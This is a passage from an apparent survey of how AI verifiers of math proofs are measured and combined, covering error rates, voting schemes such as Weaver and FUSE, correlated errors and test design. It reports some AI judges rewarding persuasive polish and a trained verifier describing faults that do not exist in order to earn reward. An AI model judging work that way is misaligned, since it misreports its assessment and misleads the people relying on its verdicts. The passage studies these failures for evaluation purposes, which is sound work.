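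| Prompt | Training | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC | none | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| OPC | reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| GIMO | none | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| GIMO | reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the OPC prompt, training more than doubled precision on proofs but raised it by only 2 points on final answers, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that the model mostly learned to recognise bad proof style, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold, rather than to reason better about the mathematics.

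The table supports the claim about the threshold. The trained model with the OPC prompt performs much like the untrained model with the GIMO prompt, so training had roughly the same effect as a stricter prompt. On final-answer problems, the figures imply that the trained model accepted far fewer wrong solutions (10 percent instead of 44) but also far fewer right ones (17 percent instead of 67). Its checks on those problems also shortened from about 8,600 to 6,100 tokens.

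The part about style is less certain. A missing justification is a real fault in a proof, so a model that learns to notice one has learned something about content. The training set may also have been too small or too easy to teach more. It had only about 3,000 proofs, on easier problems than those in the competition test, and the people who labeled the corpus were right an estimated 90.4 percent of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues expect that larger gains would need harder proofs and longer training.

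OPC-R1-8B, another verifier trained on the same corpus, scored 83.8 percent on the corpus's own test set but only 71.5 percent on the solutions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* attributes the drop to harder problems and stronger solvers, whose wrong solutions are more convincing. The drop fits both explanations, since a verifier would struggle with such solutions whether it had seen too few hard proofs or relied on appearance. One could distinguish the two by rewriting the same argument in several styles and checking whether the verdict changes.

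General-purpose judges are also too generous with university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of proofs, while human experts passed 67.7 percent. If both rates cover the same proofs, the model passed at least about 70 percent of the proofs that the experts failed. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers say these models sometimes reward persuasive language. But inflated scores alone don't show this, because a judge could equally give them by filling in a proof's gaps itself or by missing errors.

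A polished solution can be less thoroughly checked than one that looks worse. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on one problem in economic theory by three methods. The most polished result came from a single pass that nobody had checked numerically, while the output of a team of agents was full of notes marking claims as unproved. A verifier that rewards polish and penalises such notes would prefer the single-pass result. The comparison covers only one problem, and Koren presents all the results as unverified.

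A verifier that judges a solution by its appearance tends to praise it instead of checking it. Words such as "clean", "clear" and "well structured" describe the presentation, and GPT-5's summary of the polygon proof used both "clean" and "clear". The prompt can require the verifier to support any praise with a calculation or a quoted premise. Rewriting the solution as plain lemmas can also help by removing its layout and confident tone, as long as the rewriting does not fix errors in the argument.

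Giving a verifier the known answer also makes it less likely to be misled by a solution's appearance, but only when the solution's final answer is wrong. With known answers in the prompt, the trained Qwen model reached 99.3 percent precision on final answers, although it still rejected almost four fifths of the correct ones. A known answer would not have helped a verifier reject the polygon proof, because its final answer was correct.

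### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier can reject a wrong solution without finding its error. Suppose a verifier had rejected the polygon proof because of an earlier step, which uses the fact that C(p − 1, i) leaves the same remainder as (−1)ⁱ when divided by a prime p. The verdict would have been correct, but the objection would have been mistaken, because that fact is true. The same verifier would probably reject a correct proof that used it.

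*AdvancedMathBench* measures how often verdicts and reasons come apart. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs at university level, marking the first fatal error in each invalid proof as well as any minor slips. The researchers then counted rejections in two ways, once by the verdict alone and once requiring the verifier's explanation to agree with the experts' analysis:

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a matching explanation |
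|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average drop across 11 models was 12.3 points. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs than GPT-5.5, but when it rejected one, it had nearly always found the problem. About one in 13 of its correct rejections lacked a matching explanation, compared with about one in four of GPT-5.5's.

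Not every mismatch is an invented error, since the explanation may be incomplete or mention only a minor slip. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the explanations matched, but it agreed with human experts 96.7 percent of the time. The rejection rates are also low partly because the researchers kept proofs on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy to judge.

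When a judge reports an error that doesn't exist, it does little harm if the solution is thrown away. It does more harm if the solver uses the objection to revise its work, because the solver may rewrite a correct step and leave a real error in place.

Training can encourage a verifier to invent errors. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward for the score was 1 minus its distance from an expert's score. If the expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave 0 earned the full reward, even if the fault it described did not exist.

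The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the faults reported by the verifier were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. An invented fault could now reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. These ratings came from the same model used in the reward, so the improvement may partly reflect the verifier learning to satisfy that model.

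*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gets a similar check without retraining the verifier, by having a separate model call examine each reported error. Accuracy figures alone would not show whether such a check is needed. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the retrained verifier's explanations were rated much better, but its scores were no more accurate.

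## Combining several verdicts

Combining several verdicts on the same candidate solution can improve a weak verifier. The verdicts can come from repeating one prompt, giving the model different prompts, or using different models. Repeating a prompt can change the verdict because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Different prompts make the model check for different errors, and different models may miss different errors.

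A majority rule accepts a solution if more than half of the verdicts are acceptances, and a unanimity rule accepts it only if all of them are. A threshold rule requires some other number of acceptances, such as eight out of 12. Requiring more acceptances makes the combined verifier stricter, so both t and f fall. How much f falls depends on whether the verdicts are wrong about the same solutions.

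### Five verdicts with and without shared errors

Take the example verifier, which accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 15 percent of wrong ones, and 10,000 candidates at a base rate of 5 percent. Suppose first that its errors are independent, so that each verdict on a wrong solution has a 15 percent chance of being an acceptance, whatever the other verdicts were. The chance of five acceptances in a row is then:

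correct solution: 0.90⁵ = 0.59

wrong solution: 0.15⁵ = 0.00008

Requiring a unanimous verdict keeps about 295 of the 500 correct solutions and, on average, fewer than one of the 9,500 wrong ones. This raises precision from 24 to 99.8 percent.

Now suppose that 10 percent of wrong solutions always pass because they contain an error the verifier never detects, and that the rest pass each check 5.6 percent of the time. The verifier still accepts 15 percent of wrong solutions on a single check (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.056), so a test with one check per solution could not distinguish it from the first verifier. But 950 wrong solutions now pass all five checks, alongside the same 295 correct ones, so precision is 24 percent.

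| Rule | Correct solutions accepted | Precision, independent errors | Precision, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 24% | 24% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 99% | 66% | 34% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 99.8% | 24% |

With shared errors, unanimity is no more precise than a single verdict and rejects a third of the correct solutions that a single verdict would accept. The majority rule does better, but it is already close to the highest precision possible, because repetition removes random errors but not shared ones. Even a rule that accepted every correct solution and no wrong ones except those 950 would have a precision of only 34.5 percent.

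### Repeating one prompt

Huang and Yang's system for olympiad problems used a unanimity rule, accepting a solution only if it passed the verifier five times. They had observed that the verifier seldom missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure either. More runs do catch missed errors when the misses are random, but taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix GPT-5's false acceptances of GPT-OSS's proofs.

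Huang and Yang's rule keeps more than the 59 percent of correct solutions shown in the table, because their solver revises rejected solutions. Revision also gives wrong solutions more chances to pass, and those that eventually pass five times are likely to have errors the verifier can't detect.

Additional judgements bring diminishing returns. When Mahdavi and colleagues used repeated judgements to choose the best of several proofs, the choices stopped improving at around 32 judgements per proof.

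Counting votes can ignore useful information in the written checks. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of the repeated checks often found the mistake. They had the model compare its own checks and pick the best one, then took the majority over five such choices. The table compares this method with an ordinary majority of five on the 204 competition proofs. The false acceptance rates are estimates based on the earlier assumption that one proof in six was correct.

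| Verifier | Method | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | majority vote | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3 | best check | 94% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | majority vote | 99% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | best check | 91% | 15% |

Balanced accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen but did not change for GPT-OSS-120B, which mostly became stricter. Using the method to choose among proofs, instead of accepting or rejecting them, brought no improvement.

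### Varying the prompt

Naik and colleagues combined both kinds of variation in a vote of 12 calls to one model. Five calls repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one that checks the conditions of every theorem the proof uses. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. The general prompt therefore has a lot of influence. If all five general calls reject a proof, it fails, because only seven calls remain. If all five accept it, only three of the specialised calls need to accept it too.

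Claude Code found this combination by trying prompts and thresholds on 200 proofs with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and the researchers chose among the best candidates on 400 further examples. The combination also worked for models that had played no part in the search. On ProofBench, the dataset from Ma and colleagues, it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. Self-consistency, measured here as the share of proofs that get the same verdict three times in a row, rose from 76.8 to 92.0 percent. (The paper gives 9.1 points as the largest gain in balanced accuracy, but these figures differ by 9.7.)

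To test whether the variety of prompts mattered, the researchers also ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards. This did worse than the varied prompts on both measures. When the repeated prompt gave uncertain verdicts on a proof, the number of acceptances stayed close to the threshold, so the combined verdict flipped from one run to the next. The specialised prompts cover different aspects of a proof, so their votes were less correlated and the total was more stable.

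Raising the reasoning effort per call is an alternative to making more calls. On a subset of 400 proofs, it also improved the open models' accuracy and consistency. It usually helped less than the 12-call vote at the lower effort setting, but GPT-OSS-120B had higher balanced accuracy with more reasoning than with the vote.

Verdicts from varied prompts still share many errors. On a set of 1,000 proofs that included the 200 from the search, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12-call vote accepted 14 percent of wrong proofs and rejected 14 percent of correct ones. If 12 verdicts had independent errors and a false acceptance rate of 15 percent each, fewer than one wrong proof in 10,000 would get eight acceptances. At a base rate of 5 percent, the vote's precision would be 24 percent, the same as for a single verdict from the example verifier.

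### Mixing models and weighting their votes

Mahdavi and colleagues also averaged the scores of different models to choose among eight proofs for each of 60 problems. The mixture was rarely better than the best judge in it. The one exception included a small model trained on graded proofs from the same collection as the test. That training probably gave the small model information the others lacked.

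When every judge has an equal vote, several weak judges can outvote a good one. The 33 verifiers that Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer. Weights learned from plenty of labelled solutions beat a simple average by up to 11.2 points, but accuracy fell by 20.1 percent on average when only 1 percent of the data was labelled. The researchers therefore developed Weaver, which estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

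It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy without an answer key, but a small invented example shows how. Verifiers A, B and C judge a set of solutions, half of them correct. Each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions, and their errors are independent. If two verifiers have accuracies p and q, then:

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of solutions, A and C on 58 percent, and B and C on 56 percent. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for A. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and A is 90 percent accurate. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 60 percent for C.

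These accuracies determine the weights. A's acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B's rejection divides the odds by 4, and C's divides them by 1.5. If A accepts a solution and B and C reject it, even odds become 1.5 to 1 in its favour, although most of the judges rejected it.

Weaver does the same with many verifiers:

1. It converts every score to an accept or a reject and drops verifiers that seem too unreliable.
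2. It estimates the base rate b from a small labelled sample, about 1 percent of the data.
3. It counts how often each verifier accepts, and how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same solution.
4. It searches for the values of t and f that best reproduce those counts. For verifiers i and j, the share of solutions that both accept should be b·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − b)·fᵢ·fⱼ.
5. It combines the votes on each solution into a probability that the solution is correct, and picks the solution with the highest.

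Steps 4 and 5 assume that the verifiers' votes are independent of one another among correct solutions and among incorrect ones. Shared errors violate this assumption, and the method treats the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. In the example, suppose B and C make some of the same mistakes and therefore agree on 64 percent of solutions instead of 56. Their true accuracies are unchanged, but the calculation now estimates A's accuracy at 76 percent and B's at 96, so A, the better verifier, gets less weight than B.

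Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was right 68.4 percent of the time, the most common answer 72.2 percent, and the answer chosen by Weaver, which combines the scores of over 30 verifiers, 87.7 percent. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9 percent. Running that many verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so they also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98 percent of Weaver's performance.

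### Weighting without any labels

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels and relaxed the assumption about errors. The FUSE method assumes only that the errors of any three verifiers are independent, not that all the verifiers' errors are jointly independent. It also tries to make that weaker assumption more nearly true.

First, FUSE chooses the score at which each verifier's output counts as an acceptance, looking for cut-offs that make the verifiers' errors look least dependent. To assess dependence without labels, it uses covariance, which measures how strongly votes rise and fall together. If any three verifiers are independent in the required sense, the covariance of all three votes divided by the covariance of the first two depends only on the third verifier. FUSE therefore checks how much this ratio changes when the same third verifier is combined with different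 pairs. A large change proves that the independence assumption is false, but the assumption can also be false when the change is small.

Second, it estimates the base rate and each verifier's t and f from these covariances. This requires more than half of the verifiers to be better than chance.

Third, it uses each group of three verifiers to calculate how likely a solution is to be correct, and averages the results over all the groups. It uses these averages as provisional labels to learn weights for the original scores, then picks the solution with the highest weighted score.

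Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on the Weaver data and on two harder sets. For the harder sets, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 50 to each of 123 olympiad-level problems. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Humanity's Last Exam | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
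| One answer at random | 78.0% | 42.9% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Best single verifier | 87.2% | 59.1% | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average of verifiers | 92.4% | 60.1% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 66.4% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 92.8% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 63.8% |

Finding the best single verifier requires labels, so that row is not an option for someone who has none. Weaver used labels for 5 percent of the questions in this comparison.

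On MATH-500, the simple average provided nearly all of the gain, and the weights added about a point. On the olympiad problems, the verifiers were about equally good and their errors were close to independent, so weighting had nothing to correct. The weights mattered most on GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a simple average was slightly worse than choosing at random. FUSE beat a random choice there by 2.2 points, but that is about 14 questions, so some of the lead may be luck.

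These results seem to conflict with Mahdavi and colleagues' finding that mixtures rarely beat the best judge. But Lee and colleagues scored choices by their final answers, while Mahdavi and colleagues had models choose among proofs. The mixtures also differ in the number of verifiers and how similar they are. These studies did not test Weaver or FUSE on accepting or rejecting a single proof.

No weighting scheme based only on votes can detect a wrong solution that every verifier accepts. In the earlier calculation with shared errors, the 950 undetected wrong solutions always get five acceptances, while a correct solution gets five only 59 percent of the time. Ranking solutions by votes would therefore put those wrong solutions first.

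### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that nine frontier judges amount to about two effective votes, a figure from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. That study tested sentence meaning, not mathematics: nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also the much smaller GPT-4o mini, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

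Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair. If the average correlation is r, then k judges are worth this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, five verdicts from the example verifier with shared errors are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones on wrong solutions, where the correlation between any two of its verdicts is 0.63.

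The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of items, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 effective votes, and on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more correlated. This matters for verifiers because they usually reason first, though nobody appears to have calculated effective votes for panels that judge proofs.

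Choosing judges from different developers helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models that chose between two responses. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was much lower, at 0.07. Here are four of their panels on the same 400 pairs:

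| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the most effective votes was not the most accurate, because many of its judges were weak. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the panel of 11 was the most accurate. A panel therefore needs good judges that make different mistakes, but the best models currently seem to make many of the same ones.

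It is also unclear whether changing the prompt or changing the model makes verdicts more independent. Hossain and colleagues prompted each of five open models in two styles. On one dataset, verdicts from the same model under the two prompts shared fewer errors than verdicts from different models did, and on another they shared more.

Kohli tested weighted votes too, and they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. (A less stable method closed 21 percent on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.) Weaver gained much more, probably because its verifiers varied enormously in quality, so giving the better ones more weight could help a lot. Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28 and 36 percent, and their main weakness was that they tended to be wrong about the same solutions, which weighting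 does little to correct.

The number of effective votes can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels in one dataset so that a group of judges with the same bias would often be wrong together. The average correlation fell and the panel's number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority verdicts became less reliable. For a panel of verifiers, a more informative measure is the number of known wrong solutions that every member accepts, since no voting rule can reject those without also rejecting correct solutions that were also accepted unanimously.

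## Measuring a verifier before relying on it

Anyone relying on a verifier, or a panel of them, needs to know t and f for the kind of solutions it will judge. Published scores rarely provide these values because they are based on other solvers and other problems. On some test sets, verifiers can also score well by using cues unrelated to correctness. Running your own test is usually more informative, provided it has enough solutions and reliable labels.

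### A test procedure

1. Before looking at any verdicts, write down what counts as a correct solution and how you will count unreadable replies.
2. Have the solver you will actually use write several solutions to each problem.
3. Have two experts label each solution without seeing the verifier's verdict, then discuss any disagreement.
4. For each problem, keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Put problems that the solver never gets right in a separate set.
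5. Divide the problems into two groups. Use one to choose the model, prompt and voting rule, and the other only for the final measurement.
6. Run the complete verifier several times on every solution, at the reasoning effort you will use in practice.
7. Report t and f separately, each with an interval, and say how often the verdict changed between runs. Give separate rates for each field and level of difficulty if there are enough solutions.

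Step 4 accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, each with nine correct solutions and one wrong one, and 50 hard problems, each with one correct solution and nine wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every solution to the easy problems and rejects every solution to the hard ones has a balanced accuracy of 90 percent without reading any solutions. If every problem has equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the same verifier scores 50 percent.

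Balancing changes the base rate, so precision has to be calculated with the formula in the first section, using the base rate expected in practice. It also removes the problems that the solver can't solve, where any solution the verifier accepts is wrong. The trial in which GPT-5 judged 48 wrong proofs covered this case, and testing the verifier on a separate set of these problems shows how it behaves on them.

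The split in step 5 has to be by problem because solutions to one problem often share an error. A prompt tuned on some of them will probably catch the same error in the rest. The final measurement also needs fresh problems because the top score among many prompts is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true balanced accuracy of 80 percent, and each is tested on 100 right and 100 wrong solutions. If their measurement errors are independent, the best one will score about 85 percent.

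Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b label every step of the solutions in *Hard2Verify*. They scored its labels by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of t and 1 − f, which is low if either is low. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score from 61.5 to 74.6.

### How many solutions a test needs

GPT-5 accepted seven of the 48 wrong proofs, but another 48 proofs would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, its two ends are:

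(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95 percent interval, which here runs from about 7 to 27 percent. The table shows the interval around an observed false acceptance rate of 15 percent for different sample sizes. The last column gives the corresponding precision at a base rate of 5 percent, assuming t is exactly 0.90.

| Wrong solutions tested | Accepted | 95% interval for f | Precision |
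|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5–36% | 12–47% |
| 100 | 15 | 9–23% | 17–34% |
| 400 | 60 | 12–19% | 20–29% |
| 1,600 | 240 | 13–17% | 22–26% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many solutions. Only wrong solutions count towards f, so a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct solutions belongs in the second row.

A verifier that accepts no wrong solutions in a test may still accept some in use. If its actual false acceptance rate is f, the chance that it accepts none of n wrong solutions is (1 − f)ⁿ. For n = 300 and f = 0.01, this is 4.9 percent, so a test with no acceptances among 300 wrong solutions can't rule out a rate near 1 percent. In general, when a test has no false acceptances, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. If 1 percent of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts correct solutions at a rate of t = 0.90, a false acceptance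 rate of 1 percent would mean that slightly more than half of the accepted solutions are wrong.

These intervals assume that the solutions are independent, but the 48 proofs that GPT-5 judged were for only two problems. The formula for effective votes in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect if we replace the judges with proofs of the same problem. If each problem had 24 proofs and the correlation between verdicts on the same problem was 0.2, the 48 proofs would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The interval from 7 to 27 percent is therefore too narrow as an estimate for new problems.

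With more problems, resampling can allow for this. One draws as many problems as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each, and recalculates t and f. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results for each rate gives an interval. The method fails if the verifier accepted no wrong solutions, because every draw then gives a false acceptance rate of zero.

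Running a verifier again on the same solutions does not increase the sample size. The system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* rejected all ten invalid proofs in each of three runs. With ten proofs, the Wilson interval for the false acceptance rate has an upper limit of 28 percent. Counting the three runs as 30 proofs would wrongly lower that limit to 11 percent. The repeated runs do show that the verdicts are stable.

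Small audits of accepted solutions have the same limitation. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests whether models can prove research-level theorems in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 judges each proof three times, and a proof is accepted if at least two verdicts are favourable. All ten accepted proofs were correct, but with so few proofs, the confidence interval for precision still starts at 72 percent. An audit of accepted proofs also can't show how many correct ones the verifier rejected.

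The best way to compare two verifiers is to run both on the same solutions and count the disagreements. Suppose A accepts 30 of 200 wrong solutions and B accepts 20. The difference may be more than luck even though the confidence intervals for these rates overlap. If A also accepts all 20 that B accepts, the ten disagreements all favour B, and a fair coin would give a split that uneven only 0.2 percent of the time. If only five of the wrong solutions are accepted by both, the disagreements split 25 to 15 in B's favour, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time.

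### Shortcuts in test sets

A large sample doesn't help if a verifier can tell right solutions from wrong ones by something other than correctness. On the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, Mahdavi and colleagues scored 75.3 percent with their small text classifier and 65.1 percent with their rule about triangles and hyphens. A verifier's score on those proofs has to be compared with these figures as well as with 50 percent.

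Other test sets have similar imbalances. Mahdavi and colleagues use 204 competition proofs, and most of the correct ones come from Gemini. In *Hard2Verify*, only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are entirely correct, so a rule that rejects everything in that model's style would judge 68 of them correctly.

The Putnam solutions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* have a more serious imbalance, because the valid ones are official and the invalid ones come from frontier models. A verifier could get a perfect score just by detecting model-written text. The official solutions are also public, so they may have been in the verifier's training data. There is no evidence that the verifiers used either cue, and both methods in the study judged the same solutions. Still, the reported error rates may not hold when the correct solutions are also written by a model.

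Mahdavi and colleagues addressed this by adding a set of final-answer problems, each with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Anyone building a test can also check for shortcuts by training a small classifier on the solutions, or by trying simple rules based on length, layout and author. If any of these predicts correctness much better than chance, the test set needs rebalancing.

### Errors in the labels

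Expert labels contain mistakes, which limit how well a test can distinguish between good verifiers. An estimated 90.4 percent of the labels in the Open Proof Corpus are correct, so a perfect verifier would score only about 90.4 percent. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.7 percent when the majority of its eight verdicts was used.

The model's true accuracy could be higher or lower than its measured accuracy, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the proofs. About 9.6 percent of the labels are wrong. If the model disagreed with all of the wrong labels, the test counted those correct judgments as errors, and its true accuracy is 97.3 percent. If it agreed with all of them, its true accuracy is 78.1 percent. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the test set is unsuitable for evaluating strong verifiers.

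Label errors distort the measured false acceptance rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose 15 of 300 solutions labelled wrong are actually correct, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct solutions but never a wrong one. It will accept 13 or 14 of the 15, so its false acceptance rate will appear to be about 4.5 percent when it is actually zero. Having an expert reread every apparent false acceptance, without knowing the verdict, would correct this. But if the verifier and whoever labelled a solution both missed an error in it, the label and the verdict will agree, so a random sample of the agreements needs rereading too.

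Some researchers use a model to label the test set. For example, GPT-5 labelled one of the three datasets used in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). A score on that dataset measures agreement with GPT-5, so a verifier loses credit for rejecting a flawed proof that GPT-5 labelled correct.

### Planting errors on purpose

Another way to get wrong solutions with known labels is to add errors to correct ones, as Ospanov and colleagues did with solutions to olympiad problems. They matched each part of a reference solution to a line of the marking scheme, chose a target grade at random, and added errors that should lower the solution to that grade. An error loses more points if the rest of the proof depends on the step it is in.

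The two annotators gave the same grade to 58 percent of the 48 solutions and were within one point of each other on 85 percent. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.76, where 1 means identical grades. But if a solution needs a 7 to count as correct, a one-point difference can change its label.

Models using standard methods stayed below 0.70 in agreement with the human grades when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Ospanov and colleagues also tried a method in which the model argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly judges how fair those arguments are. Compared with taking the majority of 16 ordinary grades, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and marking scheme, so it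 can't be used for open problems.

Planting errors by hand is slow, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions, then criticise and revise its work. On problems from the same olympiad, the graders' agreement with the intended grades was 0.07 higher when the model had planted the errors than when people had, so model-planted errors seem to make a slightly easier test.

Planted errors may not represent the mistakes that solvers make, which is why Pandit and colleagues avoided them. In *AdvancedMathBench*, 41 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs pursued the wrong objective or misread the problem. Changing one step of a reference solution is unlikely to produce such a failure, because the overall plan is still sound. The changed step may also contradict the rest of the proof, whereas a strong solver's mistakes are often consistent with what follows.

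Testing a verifier on planted errors can make it look safer than it is. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the trained scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 percent of artificially corrupted solutions. The low rate is partly due to the model's strictness, since it also rejected 39.2 percent of correct solutions, but the corruptions may also have been easy to spot.

Planted errors are still useful for finding out what a verifier misses. The tester knows where the error is and can check whether the verifier's objection identifies it. Including both the original solution and the damaged copy in the test also removes most shortcuts the verifier could use, because the two differ only at the error.

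A test set can combine planted and natural errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) does this for a related task, checking whether a statement in a formal language matches the original mathematics. One of its test sets has 471 statements, including deliberate alterations, past errors from the project that produced the statements, and misprints in the source. Separate error rates for each kind would show whether the planted errors are easier to catch.

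### Results on three sets of proofs

*Hard2Verify*, *AdvancedMathBench* and *QEDBENCH* all use proofs written by models and labelled by experts, but they define success differently:

| Test set | Level | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify* | Mostly olympiad | Every step is valid and adequately supported |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Undergraduate and doctoral exams | The proof has no fatal error, though it may have small slips |
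| *QEDBENCH* | Advanced undergraduate and early graduate | An expert gives it at least 0.9 out of 1 |

*Hard2Verify* is the strictest, because a step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7 percent there, but it got credit for objecting to any step of a wrong solution, even a valid step. Its balanced accuracy fell to 70.6 percent when it had to name the first wrong step, and was 76.7 percent when the researchers had it label every step and took the first one it marked wrong. Weaker models mostly failed by accepting nearly every step.

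The other two papers give the acceptance rates of individual verifiers:

| Test set | Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvancedMathBench* | GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76% |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74% |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 67% |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 67% |
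| *QEDBENCH* | GPT-5.2 Pro | about 91% | 38.0% | 77% |
| *QEDBENCH* | DeepSeek-V3 | 87.7% | 39.6% | 74% |
| *QEDBENCH* | Llama 4 Maverick | about 98% | 74.8% | 61% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the models' overall pass rates.)

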